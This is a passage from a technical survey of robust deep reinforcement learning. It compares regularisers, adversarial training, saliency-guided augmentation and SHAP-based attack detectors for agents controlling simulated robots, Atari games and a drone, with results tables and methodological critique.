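The state-adversarial (SA) regulariser, from the 2020 paper by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, penalises the largest change in the action distribution that any allowed perturbation could cause. RADIAL, by Oikarinen and colleagues, takes the value of actions into account by assuming that an attack gives each better-than-average action its lowest possible probability and each worse-than-average action its highest.

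The three-action example, with its harmless feature X and harmful feature Y, shows how they differ. With probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, the advantages equal the $Q$-values of 10, 10 and −90. With a budget of 0.1 for each feature:

| | X alone | Y alone |
|---|---|---|
| True loss of expected return | 0 | 1 |
| SA regulariser: largest change in distribution | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| RADIAL: estimated loss | 2 | 1 |

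The SA regulariser penalises the harmless feature ten times as much as the harmful one. RADIAL reduces this ratio to two, but still overestimates the effect of X because it lowers the probabilities of both good actions at once, when in reality one rises as the other falls.

WocaR, by Liang and colleagues, instead estimates each action's worst-case value $Q_{\text{wc}}$, the return to expect if the attack continues, and trains the policy to prefer actions for which this value is high. It can therefore teach an agent to take the wide bridge even if its network remains as sensitive to perturbations as before.

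### One family of bounds

*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) relates all three methods to the return that a policy $\pi$ loses under the strongest attack. Here $\pi^{\text{wc}}$ is the policy's behaviour under that attack, $D$ is the average total variation distance between $\pi$ and $\pi^{\text{wc}}$, $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward and $A_{\max}$ is the largest absolute advantage. The averages are over the states that the policy visits without an attack.

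| Method | Upper bound on $J(\pi) - J(\pi^{\text{wc}})$ |
|---|---|
| SA regulariser | $\dfrac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, D$ |
| RADIAL | $-\dfrac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi^{\text{wc}}}\big[A(s,a)\big] + \dfrac{2\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, D$ |
| WocaR | $-\dfrac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A_{\text{wc}}(s,a)\big] + \dfrac{4R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, D$ |

The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is squared in the bound for the SA regulariser because it arises twice. Any return lies between $-R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ and $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so moving a share $D$ of the probability from the best action to the worst at one step lowers the expected return by at most $2R_{\max}D/(1-\gamma)$. Summing the discounted losses over all steps gives another factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

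At $\gamma = 0.99$, $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ is 10,000, and the SA bound becomes $20,000\,R_{\max}D$. Andam and colleagues correct the constant in the 2020 version of this bound, which was about 1% lower at this $\gamma$. Both versions are informative only when $D$ is below about 1%. The corrected bound guarantees a loss of at most $10\,R_{\max}$, a tenth of the highest possible return, only when $D$ is 0.0005 or less. Real policies can tolerate much larger changes, because most changes of action reduce the return by far less than the worst case and many don't reduce it at all.

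All three bounds contain $D$, which the SA regulariser reduces. Andam and colleagues take this as a reason to combine the regulariser with RADIAL or WocaR. The constants are too large for the bounds to be used to predict how much this helps, so the evidence for combining them has to come from experiments.

### Results under learned attacks

Andam and colleagues tested the combinations against three attacks, robust Sarsa, SA-RL and PA-AD, on three simulated robots. They trained 2,328 attackers for each method and robot, with different settings. SA-RL doesn't use the victim's gradients, so this test is a much stronger check against masking than the four attacks on DIGR.

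The "adaptive" versions raise the penalty weight while the estimated loss under attack exceeds a tolerance and lower it otherwise. Each cell gives the return without an attack, then the lowest return under the three kinds of attack.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA regulariser | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| SA regulariser, adaptive | 4,983 / 4,802 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 5,763 / 3,866 |
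| RADIAL | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| RADIAL + SA | 5,272 / 4,614 | 2,877 / 1,054 | 4,588 / 3,977 |
| RADIAL + SA, adaptive | 5,903 / 3,728 | 2,617 / 1,487 | 5,585 / 4,644 |
| WocaR | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| WocaR + SA | 4,786 / 4,397 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 4,800 / 4,444 |

Adding the SA regulariser to RADIAL or WocaR raised the return under every attack on every robot. The undefended PPO agents described earlier fell to returns of −660, 160 and 804 on the same three robots with the same attack budgets, so the best regularised agents are far more robust. But even with the best method, the Hopper agent loses over 40% of its return under attack.

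The differences between individual methods are less certain, because Andam and colleagues report only one agent per method and robot, chosen for its performance under attack, and some returns vary widely between episodes. The performance of the adaptive versions also depends on the tolerance. On HalfCheetah, the adaptive version of RADIAL + SA had a return of 4,680 under the robust Sarsa attack with a tolerance of 20%, but only 888 with 10%.

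On Atari, Nie and colleagues compared SortRL with DQN versions of the same regularisers under ten-step PGD attacks. Each cell gives the score without an attack, then the score under attack at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 5/255.

| Game | DQN | SA regulariser | WocaR | RADIAL | SortRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.9 / 0 | 30.0 / 27.7 | 31.2 / 21.1 | 33.2 / 29.1 | 33.9 / 33.9 |
| RoadRunner | 43,390 / 0 | 45,870 / 3,350 | 44,156 / 3,490 | 44,495 / 23,820 | 43,697 / 40,905 |
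| Pong | 21 / −20.9 | 21 / −19.8 | 21 / −20.7 | 21 / 21 | 21 / 21 |
| BankHeist | 1,326 / 0 | 1,238 / 1,130 | 1,220 / 1,094 | 1,350 / 1,183 | 1,324 / 1,318 |

SortRL did best or tied for best under attack in all four games. However, the coverage figures for its guarantee are for a budget of 1/255, and its scores at 5/255 depend on PGD attacks. A SortRL unit gives most of its inputs very small weights, so its gradient may guide PGD poorly. Nie and colleagues also tried attacks with random starting points on Freeway and BankHeist, at budgets of 5/255 and above. SortRL generally still did better than the other methods, but none of these attacks was learned.

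### The cost in clean reward and computation

A policy needs some sensitivity to its observations to act well, so strong smoothing can lower its reward even without an attack. In the robot experiments, adding the SA regulariser to WocaR cut the clean return on Walker2d from 6,403 to 4,800. In Freeway, the SA regulariser lowered a DQN agent's clean score by about 11%. Such losses aren't inevitable, since SortRL matched or nearly matched the ordinary DQN in all four Atari games.

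Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that the effect on clean return can also depend on the learning algorithm. They tested LipsNet++, which uses a gradient penalty to limit the policy's Jacobian. With PPO, it lowered the clean return from 2,658 to 1,878 on Hopper and from 3,510 to 2,344 on Walker, but raised it from 1,411 to 2,297 on Ant. With SAC, another common algorithm, the return on Walker was slightly higher with the penalty than without it.

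Ahn and colleagues propose penalising only the change in action from one time step to the next. This restricts the policy along the directions in which observations move, and in their tests it made actions smoother without lowering the return. They prove that the penalty also limits the difference in action between states that can lead to the same next state. This limit helps with ordinary sensor noise, but the proof doesn't cover adversarial perturbations that create observations the environment would never produce.

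Training takes a moderate amount of computation. In Ross and Doshi-Velez's experiments, double backpropagation slightly more than doubled the time per batch, while adversarial training roughly tripled it. In the robot experiments, training took 2.2 hours with the SA regulariser, 2.5 hours with RADIAL + SA and 3.0 hours with the adaptive version of RADIAL + SA. Testing took far more computation, with the full set of learned attacks using about 1,382 CPU-hours for each method on each robot.

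## Can attributions choose the input changes a policy trains on?

Researchers can make a policy more robust by training it on altered observations instead of adding a penalty to the loss. They can use an attribution to choose which parts of each observation to alter, in one of two opposite ways. Hardening alters the features that the policy relies on, so that it learns to act well when those features are wrong. Invariance training alters the features that the policy should ignore, so that it stops reacting to them.

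An attribution used for hardening must find the features whose corruption reduces return the most, while one used for invariance training must find the features that are irrelevant to the task. A gradient map measures neither directly, because it shows how the current policy reacts to small input changes.

### Adversarial training of policies

The basic form of hardening is adversarial training, in which the attack may change every feature. For an agent, the goal is

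$$\max_\theta \min_\nu \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big], \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\,|\,\nu(s_t)),$$

where the adversary $\nu$ may move each observation anywhere within the budget.

Early attempts adapted adversarial training from classifiers. They computed gradient-based perturbations during training and trained the agent on the perturbed observations. Zhang and colleagues (2020) report that in most environments this either made training unstable and worsened the agent's play, or added little robustness against strong attacks. In Pong, for example, Behzadan and Munir's adversarial training raised a DQN agent's score under attack from −21 to only −5, where a perfect score is 21. Pattanaik and colleagues trained with stronger, multi-step attacks, but mostly tested their agents against changes in the environment rather than false observations.

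Agents are probably harder to train on perturbed inputs than classifiers are. A perturbed image keeps its label, so a classifier always has a correct answer to learn from, whereas an agent under strong attack may rarely earn any reward.

Later methods alternate between training the attacker and training the policy. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) describes two versions. SA-ATLA trains an SA-RL attacker against a frozen policy, then trains the policy on episodes played against that attacker, and repeats. PA-ATLA does the same with a PA-AD attacker, which additionally uses the policy's input gradient.

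Andam and colleagues compared both with methods that train no attacker. They gave every method two million training steps, then tested every agent against the same three kinds of learned attack used on the regularised agents described earlier. Each cell gives the return without an attack, then the lowest return under attack.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-ATLA | 5,401 / 343 | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 |
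| PA-ATLA | 4,294 / 1,934 | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 |
| SA regulariser | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| Advis | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 |

Advis is their own method. It estimates the return under attack from episodes that the agent has already played without one. Using convex relaxation, it computes a worst-case probability $\pi^{\text{wc}}(a_t|s_t)$ for each action taken. It then weights each episode by

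$$\prod_t \frac{\pi^{\text{wc}}(a_t|s_t)}{\pi(a_t|s_t)},$$

so that episodes which an attack would make more likely count for more. Training on this estimate gave the best worst-case return on all three robots, though at some cost in clean return.

Alternating training did poorly here, possibly because two million steps are too few for a policy that has to keep adapting to a changing attacker. More steps would take longer, however, and SA-ATLA already took 2.1 times as long to train as ordinary PPO, and PA-ATLA 3.9 times.

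### AGMR: an attack with a learned mask

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes the adaptive gradient-masked reinforcement attack (AGMR), which, unlike these methods, selects features. AGMR attacks a PPO policy that controls ANYmal, a simulated four-legged robot, from 34 sensor readings: the height, orientation and velocities of the body, and the angle and velocity of each of 12 joints.

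At each step, the attack adds the perturbation

$$\eta = \epsilon\,\big[\beta M(s) + (1-\beta)(1-M(s))\big] \odot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_s J(s',a)\big).$$

The mask $M(s)$ is a list of zeros and ones, where ones mark critical readings. A small network learns to produce the mask through reinforcement learning, with the goal of lowering the robot's return. The gradient gives the direction of each change. The attack computes the gradient at $s'$, a copy of the observation with a little random noise added, so that the gradient doesn't vanish.

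The factor $\beta$ divides the perturbation between the critical readings and the rest. It depends on the average gradient size in each group:

$$\beta = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar g_{\text{critical}}}{\bar g_{\text{critical}} + \bar g_{\text{rest}}}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

In Zhang, Duan and colleagues' formula, the fraction inside the sigmoid lies between 0 and 1, so $\beta$ lies between $\sigma(0) = 0.5$ and $\sigma(1) = 0.73$. This contradicts their statement that $\beta$ approaches 1 when the critical gradients dominate, which would put almost the whole perturbation on the critical readings. The ratio $\beta/(1-\beta)$ is $e^x$, where $x$ is the fraction, so a critical reading changes at most 2.72 times as much as any other.

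With the budget of 0.125 used in the experiments, AGMR as printed changes critical readings by 0.063 to 0.091 and the others by 0.034 to 0.063. It is therefore a version of FGSM that makes moderately larger changes to critical readings and never uses the full budget on any reading.

The robot walked on flat ground, on hills and through a field of obstacles, for ten episodes per attack. An episode lasted up to four seconds and ended early if the robot fell. The reward favours forward speed and penalises effort. Each cell gives the mean reward and its standard deviation.

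| Attack | Flat | Hill | Obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.975 ± 0.001 | 0.920 ± 0.003 | 0.881 ± 0.011 |
| Random noise | 0.967 ± 0.003 | 0.903 ± 0.031 | 0.872 ± 0.011 |
| FGSM | 0.932 ± 0.008 | 0.811 ± 0.184 | 0.820 ± 0.021 |
| PGD | 0.831 ± 0.166 | 0.827 ± 0.090 | 0.744 ± 0.177 |
| Best of eight FGSM and PGD variants | 0.777 ± 0.197 | 0.769 ± 0.207 | 0.588 ± 0.458 |
| AGMR | 0.623 ± 0.328 | 0.698 ± 0.181 | 0.486 ± 0.572 |

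AGMR had the lowest mean reward on every terrain. Rewards varied widely between episodes because a robot that falls early loses most of its reward and one that stays up loses little. With ten episodes each, AGMR's mean reward was lower than the next-best attack's by 1.3 standard errors on flat ground, 0.8 on hills and 0.4 among obstacles. These differences are too small to establish that AGMR is the stronger attack on any one terrain, although all three are in the same direction.

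The lead over plain FGSM is much clearer on flat ground. This is surprising because FGSM changes every reading by more, which should raise the loss further, at least to first order. However, a higher loss need not mean a lower return. The noisy starting point may account for part of the difference, since a version of FGSM with a random start lowered the flat-ground reward to 0.833. Replacing the mask with a random one of the same size would measure what the mask adds, but the paper's only ablation varies the budget. None of the competing attacks is a learned adversary such as SA-RL or PA-AD.

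Zhang, Duan and colleagues then used AGMR to harden the robot's policy, training it for another 200 steps under the attack. On flat ground, the hardened policy lost less than 0.05 of reward under every attack tested, whereas the original lost about 0.2 under the strongest ones. Among obstacles, the hardened policy lost less than 0.1 and the original lost up to about 0.3.

These are large improvements for little extra training, but the only comparison is between the original policy and the hardened one. No policy had the same extra training with FGSM, PGD or random noise. The results therefore show that adversarial fine-tuning helped this robot, but not that the mask was responsible for the gain.

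### When hardening removes needed information

An attack on an important feature can erase information the agent needs. Suppose a car must brake when an obstacle is 0.50 away and should drive on when it is 0.58 away. With a budget of 0.04, an attacker can make both distances read 0.54. A policy that depends on this one reading must then treat the two situations alike, and adversarial training teaches it whichever action earns the higher average reward, such as always braking. This is sensible under attack, but when there is no attack, the car brakes even when it should drive on.

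If the car also has a camera, the same training can teach the policy to rely on the camera when the distance reading is unreliable. Hardening works best when the information is available from a second source. An attribution doesn't show whether a second source exists, because it scores the features the policy uses now.

Selecting features makes the erasure more severe if the total size of the perturbation stays fixed. A perturbation with $\ell_2$ norm $L$, spread evenly over 34 readings, changes each by $L/\sqrt{34}$, or $0.17L$. Concentrated on one reading, it changes that reading by $L$ and can hide differences 5.8 times as large.

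A poor attribution can also waste the training. In the earlier three-action example, the policy's gradient is largest for feature X, which only shifts probability between two equally good actions. Perturbing X during training doesn't lower the agent's return, so the training gives the policy no incentive to change, and the agent remains as vulnerable to changes in feature Y as before. AGMR partly avoids this by training its mask on the return.

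### Varying what the policy ignores

Invariance training grew out of a different problem. Agents that learn from images often fail when the background changes, even if the task is the same. Data augmentation alters the training images to address this, for example by blending each with a random photograph (random overlay) or passing it through a random filter (random convolution). Strong alterations help an agent generalise but can disrupt its learning. SVEA, a widely used baseline, reduces the disruption by using altered images when it estimates $Q$ but not when it computes the targets that $Q$ should match.

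Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Touch What Matters*, proposed leaving the important pixels alone. Their method, task-aware Lipschitz data augmentation (TLDA), blurs a small region around each location $(i,j)$ and computes

$$K_{ij} = \frac{D\big(\pi(\cdot|s^{(ij)}),\, \pi(\cdot|s)\big)}{d\big(s^{(ij)}, s\big)},$$

where $s^{(ij)}$ is the blurred observation, $D$ measures the change in the policy's action and $d$ the change in the image. This is close to the blurring map of Greydanus and colleagues. TLDA keeps every pixel whose score is at least the average and augments the rest. The name refers to the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio that any change could produce, but $K_{ij}$ tests only one blur per location and so can miss a pixel that is sensitive to something else.

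The main test was the DMControl Generalization Benchmark, in which agents learn to control simulated bodies such as a walker or a cart with a pole. They train against one background and then face new ones. Averaging the published returns over five tasks gives:

| Augmentation | New videos, SVEA | New videos, TLDA | New colours, SVEA | New colours, TLDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random convolution | 593 | 737 | 753 | 745 |
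| Random overlay | 736 | 741 | 749 | 764 |

TLDA did much better than SVEA in one case, where SVEA trained with random convolution handled videos poorly. Elsewhere their averages were nearly the same, so the map mainly helped when the augmentation was a bad choice. The gain was more consistent on a simulated driving task, though both methods did badly. In four kinds of unseen weather, TLDA reached a distance of 100 metres in 8% to 18% of attempts, compared with 1% to 9% for SVEA.

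Yuan and colleagues also tried preserving random patches of the image instead of the highest-scoring pixels. This hindered learning in some tasks, which suggests that the location of the preserved pixels matters. But they report only training-environment returns for this control, so it doesn't show whether the map helps with new backgrounds.

### Saliency-guided Q-networks

*Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning* (Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues, 2022) builds attribution into the training loss. Its method, SGQN, computes an attribution map of $Q(s,a)$ by guided backpropagation and converts it to a mask $M$ that keeps only the highest-scoring pixels. It then adds two loss terms to an ordinary algorithm, here soft actor-critic (SAC).

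A consistency term blacks out all the other pixels and penalises any change in $Q$:

$$L_C = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - Q(s \odot M, a)\big)^2\Big].$$

A prediction term trains a second output of the network to reproduce the original image's mask from an augmented version of the image. To do this, the network must encode where the important pixels are, even when a distracting photograph is blended in.

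Bertoin and colleagues tested SGQN on two sets of new backgrounds. The easy set replaces the background with a video, and the hard set also replaces the ground and the shadows. The table gives average returns over five tasks.

| Method | Training background | Easy videos | Hard videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 543 | 321 | 126 |
| SAC with the consistency term | 781 | 647 | 362 |
| SAC with the prediction term | 940 | 789 | 375 |
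| SGQN (both terms) | 938 | 906 | 747 |

On the hard videos, the two terms together did far better than either alone, and the best competing method scored 468. Bertoin and colleagues attribute this to a virtuous circle in which the consistency term sharpens the maps, sharper maps are better targets for the prediction term, and the improved features produce better maps. The table is consistent with this account, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement depends on the maps being right. Testing that would require training with wrong maps of the same size.

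Sun, Tu and colleagues (2025) observed in *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* that SGQN's maps often shift when the background changes. Their method, SCPL, keeps the consistency term and applies it to augmented images as well as original ones. It also penalises differences between the action probabilities for the original and augmented versions of an image, and trains the network to predict rewards and the next observation's features. They compared SCPL with earlier methods on the hard videos, on three robot-arm tasks with complex table textures, and on driving in unseen weather, scored by average distance driven.

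| Method | Hard videos | Robot arm | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 145 | −23.1 | 177 |
| SVEA (no attribution) | 467 | 46.7 | 162 |
| TLDA | 331 | not tested | not tested |
| SGQN | 747 | 42.0 | 208 |
| SCPL | 853 | 65.1 | 352 |

SCPL had the highest average on all three benchmarks. Its ablation on the hard videos gives a rough idea of how much saliency contributes. A version with the saliency terms but without SCPL's other additions scored 733, while SVEA, which also trains on both original and augmented images but doesn't use saliency, scored 467.

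Attribution helps less consistently in the other methods. SGQN did slightly worse than SVEA on the robot arm, and TLDA did worse than SVEA on all five hard-video tasks.

Sun, Tu and colleagues justify the penalty on action probabilities with a theorem that bounds the loss of return by a constant times $\gamma D^2/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $D$ is the largest change in the action distribution. This bound can't hold in general, because it is close to zero when $\gamma$ is, but an agent that picks a worse action still loses the immediate reward. The bounds behind the SA regulariser, which are proportional to $D$, support the same kind of penalty without this problem.

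### How a policy can keep the wrong cue

Invariance training can preserve a mistake that a policy has already learned. Suppose that a walking agent has learned to judge its balance from its shadow, which always matches its posture in training. The shadow's pixels then have high scores, so TLDA preserves them and the agent never has to manage without the shadow. SGQN's consistency term is zero, because blacking out everything except the shadow leaves $Q$ unchanged. Only the ordinary reward signal could correct the agent, but it won't because relying on the shadow works well throughout training.

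TLDA's results are consistent with this. It performed about as well as SVEA when only the background changed, but worse than SVEA when the ground and shadows changed too. This evidence is only suggestive, because nobody measured how much of the preserved area was ground or shadow.

The opposite mistake is to vary something that the agent needs but doesn't use yet. Early in training, a policy may respond to almost nothing relevant, and its map will mark most of the scene as unimportant. Even later, a feature can score near zero because the network is locally flat, as in the earlier example of a ReLU with zero slope. Bertoin and colleagues acknowledge that their consistency term assumes reasonably good initial maps. People can supply the maps instead. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) describes one such method, VisaRL, among its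 baselines.

### Partial protection works better

The closest thing to a controlled test comes from imitation learning. Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Domain Robustness in Behaviour Cloning via Saliency-Guided Augmentation*, trained robot arms to copy human demonstrations, with no reward and no reinforcement learning. Their method, RoboSaGA, blends each training image $x$ with an unrelated image $x_0$:

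$$x^* = m \odot x + (1-m) \odot x_0, \qquad m_i = \min(g_i,\, 0.8),$$

where $g_i$ is a gradient-based saliency score between 0 and 1. Pixels with low scores almost disappear under the unrelated image. Even the most salient pixels keep only 80% of their original value, so the policy sees some variation there too. For the first ten passes through the data, RoboSaGA leaves the images unaltered, which gives the network time to learn something about the task before its maps matter.

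Zhuang and colleagues compared this with two simpler rules, and all three altered half of each training batch. Guided erasing completely replaces the less salient pixels and leaves the rest unchanged. Random overlay ignores saliency and blends every pixel half and half. The table shows how far the success rate on three simulated tasks fell below that of an ordinary policy (trained only with random cropping) in familiar surroundings, so lower values are better.

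| Training | New background | Distracting objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping only | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Guided erasing | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| Random overlay | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| RoboSaGA | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

Guided erasing handled distracting objects well but new backgrounds badly. Like TLDA, it completely protects the salient regions, which include some of the table and background around the object. RoboSaGA's limit of 0.8 removes most of this weakness, which suggests that much of it comes from complete protection rather than from the use of saliency.

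Across four simulated tasks and three kinds of policy, the average drop was 0.24 with random overlay and 0.14 with RoboSaGA. On a real robot that had to put a toy in a cup, the drop was 0.18 with random overlay and 0.05 with RoboSaGA, with 20 trials per condition.

The comparison equalises the share of altered images but not the strength of the alteration. RoboSaGA covers unimportant regions much more heavily than a half-and-half blend does, which could explain part of its success. Training with shuffled saliency maps, which keep the same mixture of strong and weak blending but put it in the wrong places, would separate the effect of strength from the effect of location. RoboSaGA also needs more computing time than random overlay, which adds almost none. Computing a saliency map takes about 1.5 times as long as a training step, although RoboSaGA avoids much of this by reusing old maps.

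The saliency maps that produced these gains didn't always look sensible. While the robot lifted a nut, the saliency moved away from the nut, and while it inserted the nut, the front camera's map highlighted neither the nut nor the peg. Zhuang and colleagues suspect that the policy was using its other camera and joint readings. A map can therefore help choose what to vary even if it would mislead a person about the task.

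### Attributions that shape the policy itself

Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, leave the observations unchanged and use attributions to set how sharply the policy can respond to each feature. Their policy has no neural network. It stores a set of past states and computes its average action at $s$ from the actions associated with similar ones. The similarity of $s$ to a stored state $s'$ is

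$$\kappa(s,s') = \exp\Big(-\tfrac12 \sum_i \phi_i\, (s_i - s'_i)^2\Big),$$

where $\phi_i$ is the Shapley value of feature $i$ for the agent's estimate of $V$. Differentiating gives

$$\frac{\partial \kappa}{\partial s_i} = -\phi_i\,(s_i - s'_i)\,\kappa,$$

so a feature with a low score contributes little to the policy's input gradient. The method builds invariance to low-scoring features into the policy. By the same formula, it tends to make the policy steeper in the high-scoring ones, which could help an attacker who changes only those.

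Li, Shan and colleagues tested whether the method, RSA2C, withstands random noise on a task where the agent swings a pendulum upright and balances it. Returns on this task are negative, and those closer to zero are better.

| Method | Return without noise | Return with noise of variance 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| RSA2C | −140 | −153 |
| RSA2C with equal scores for all features | −693 | −762 |
| SAC | −161 | −155 |
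| PPO | −205 | −272 |

The attributions clearly helped the agent learn, since the version with equal scores never came close to solving the task. They helped less with stability. Noise worsened the return by about 10% with both learned and equal scores, and SAC, which uses no attributions, was at least as stable. The noise was random, so the experiment doesn't measure resistance to an attacker.

### Attacks and natural changes

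None of the experiments on invariance training described here included an adversarial attack. They changed the background, the colours, the lighting or the objects in view, often by large amounts and without targeting the policy's weaknesses. A policy can be robust to such changes but vulnerable to an attack, or the reverse.

In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz compared natural changes with optimised attacks on Atari agents. The natural changes included altered brightness and contrast, blurring, compression artefacts, small rotations and shifts, and a slight change of perspective. They were fixed in advance for each game and required no access to the policy. They often harmed ordinary agents as much as an optimised attack did. In JamesBond, the agent scored 285 points under a Carlini-Wagner-style attack, 70 when the picture was shifted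 by one pixel, and 45 with altered brightness and contrast. In BankHeist, it scored 15 points under the attack and 2 when the picture was rotated by 1.4 degrees.

Korkmaz then tested agents trained to be robust to adversarial perturbations, and found them more vulnerable than ordinary agents to several of these natural changes. Korkmaz calls these agents adversarially trained, but they learned with the SA regulariser, not from attacked episodes. The result therefore raises a concern about robust training in general, but doesn't show what hardening on selected features would do.

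Robustness to attacks need not carry over to other input changes, because those changes can be much larger. Moving a picture by one pixel can turn a pixel at the edge of a white object black. That is 255 times the change allowed by an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 1/255, so training within the budget does not guarantee robustness to it.

Invariance training might still give some protection against attacks. Removing many small background gradients should help much more against $\ell_\infty$ attacks than $\ell_2$ attacks, by the same argument as for DIGR. This is easy to test by running both attacks on an SGQN or SCPL agent.

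### An experiment that would settle the question

A fair test would train agents that differ only in which features the perturbations change. They would all start from the same policy and receive perturbations of the same $\ell_2$ length, for example 0.375 for the ANYmal robot. That is about the length of an AGMR perturbation if half the readings are critical and have the same average gradient as the other half.

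| Training condition | Readings changed | Change to each |
|---|---|---|
| Highest attribution | 8 | 0.133 |
| Lowest attribution | 8 | 0.133 |
| Random choice, redrawn at every step | 8 | 0.133 |
| Uniform | 34 | 0.064 |

Changing the highest-attribution readings is hardening, and changing the lowest is invariance training. If either does better than changing eight readings chosen at random, the attributions are useful for choosing which features to change. If the random choice does equally well, any advantage over uniform perturbation comes from concentrating the change on a few readings. For images, where the strength of the change can vary by pixel, shuffled attribution maps would serve as the random condition.

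Perturbations of equal length can still differ in how much harm they do, and a more harmful attack may simply train the agent harder. A second version of the experiment should therefore adjust the perturbations so that the starting policy loses the same amount of return in every condition.

Each condition must also use the same total computation, including the steps used to train any attacker and the time spent on attributions. Conditions that need less computation should receive extra training to make up the difference.

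Each condition needs several independently trained agents, and each agent needs attackers tuned to it. Andam and colleagues trained PA-AD attackers with 432 settings against six defences and picked the most damaging 5% for each defence. The six selections overlapped very little, so a small fixed set of attackers could make one training method look robust only because their settings were poorly suited to attacking agents trained that way. The tests should also include natural changes like Korkmaz's.

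The experimenters could test whether invariance training entrenches a policy's reliance on the wrong cues by adding an extra reading that indicates the best action in 90% of training episodes and is meaningless in the rest. After training, they would scramble this reading and measure how much return the agents lose. If it does, agents given invariance training should lose more than those trained with random perturbations.

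## Can attributions detect or remove an attack while the policy runs?

A detector checks each observation as it arrives and leaves the policy unchanged, whereas penalties and adversarial training change the policy before deployment. An attack that flips the action must change the margin. Integrated-gradient scores add up to the difference between the margin at the observation and the margin at the baseline, a property called completeness. The scores must therefore change too, and a detector might flag an unusual pattern in them.

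In the earlier policy with four sensor readings, the attribution scores from a baseline of zeros are 1.00, 0, 0.08 and −0.04. An $\ell_\infty$ attack with a budget of 0.3 changes them to 0.40, −0.30, −0.04 and −0.07, and the margin falls to −0.21. Feature 2 goes from zero to the largest negative score. But a real situation with the same four readings would produce the same scores, and the policy might be right to change its action. Detection can therefore work only if attacks produce observations that rarely occur in normal operation.

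In image classifiers, the attributions for attacked images tend to differ from those for ordinary ones, though not always in the same way. Jha, Jha and colleagues (2019) suggested in *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples* that an attacked image gets its wrong label from a few pixels with very high attribution scores. When they blacked out the highest-scoring pixels step by step, ordinary images tended to keep their labels and attacked ones tended to lose theirs, especially when the attack was a visible patch.

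Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024), in *PASA*, instead found that attacks on photographs spread positive scores over more pixels. Their detector adds random noise to an image and measures how much the logits and the integrated gradients change. Attacked handwritten digits reacted more to the noise than ordinary ones, but attacked small photographs reacted less, so a detector has to learn what is normal for its own kind of data. Bhusal and colleagues also show that in a one-layer network, the scores change roughly in proportion to the output. This explains why the scores react to an attack, but it also means they may add little information beyond the output.

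An attack on an agent can have little visible effect on its saliency map. In the ARB4WM benchmark, Zhang and colleagues measured the entropy of the saliency maps, which is higher when saliency is more spread out. On the one frame they analysed, attacks changed the entropy by less than 0.005 from values near 0.98, raising it for three agents and lowering it for one.

### Monitoring a drone's SHAP values

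*Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hickling, Aouf and Spencer, 2022) presents two attack detectors for a simulated drone that flies past obstacles to a goal. The drone's policy receives depth images and the goal's distance and bearing, and outputs a forward speed and turning rate. The attack applies FGSM repeatedly to the depth images.

When the attack lasted for five steps in a row, the drone completed the course 35% of the time, compared with 97% without an attack. Part of this drop came from switching off a separate obstacle-avoidance aid for the attacked flights. Without that aid, the drone completed only 80% of its flights even without an attack.

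Both detectors use SHAP values, which approximate Shapley values. One computes a value for each of the 163,840 pixels and passes them as an image to a convolutional network. The other computes values for only 48 signals in a hidden layer that summarises the depth images. A recurrent network (LSTM) then processes these values over ten time steps.

| Detector | Accuracy | Time to compute SHAP values, per step |
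|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, all pixels | 80% | 13.33 seconds |
| Recurrent, 48 hidden signals | about 90% | 0.019 seconds |

Only the recurrent detector is fast enough to use in flight, since the policy takes about 0.056 seconds to choose an action, but it could raise frequent false alarms. If the detector misclassifies 10% of clean observations, 50 clean steps would trigger about five false alarms, and the procedure stops the drone at the first one.

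Hickling and colleagues suspect that the convolutional detector missed many attacks because those attacks barely affected the drone, since only 61% of attacks changed its turning rate substantially. They did not try giving the recurrent detector the 48 signals themselves instead of the signals' SHAP values, so it isn't clear how much the attributions contribute. They also did not test an attacker who tries to avoid detection.

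### What curvature reveals

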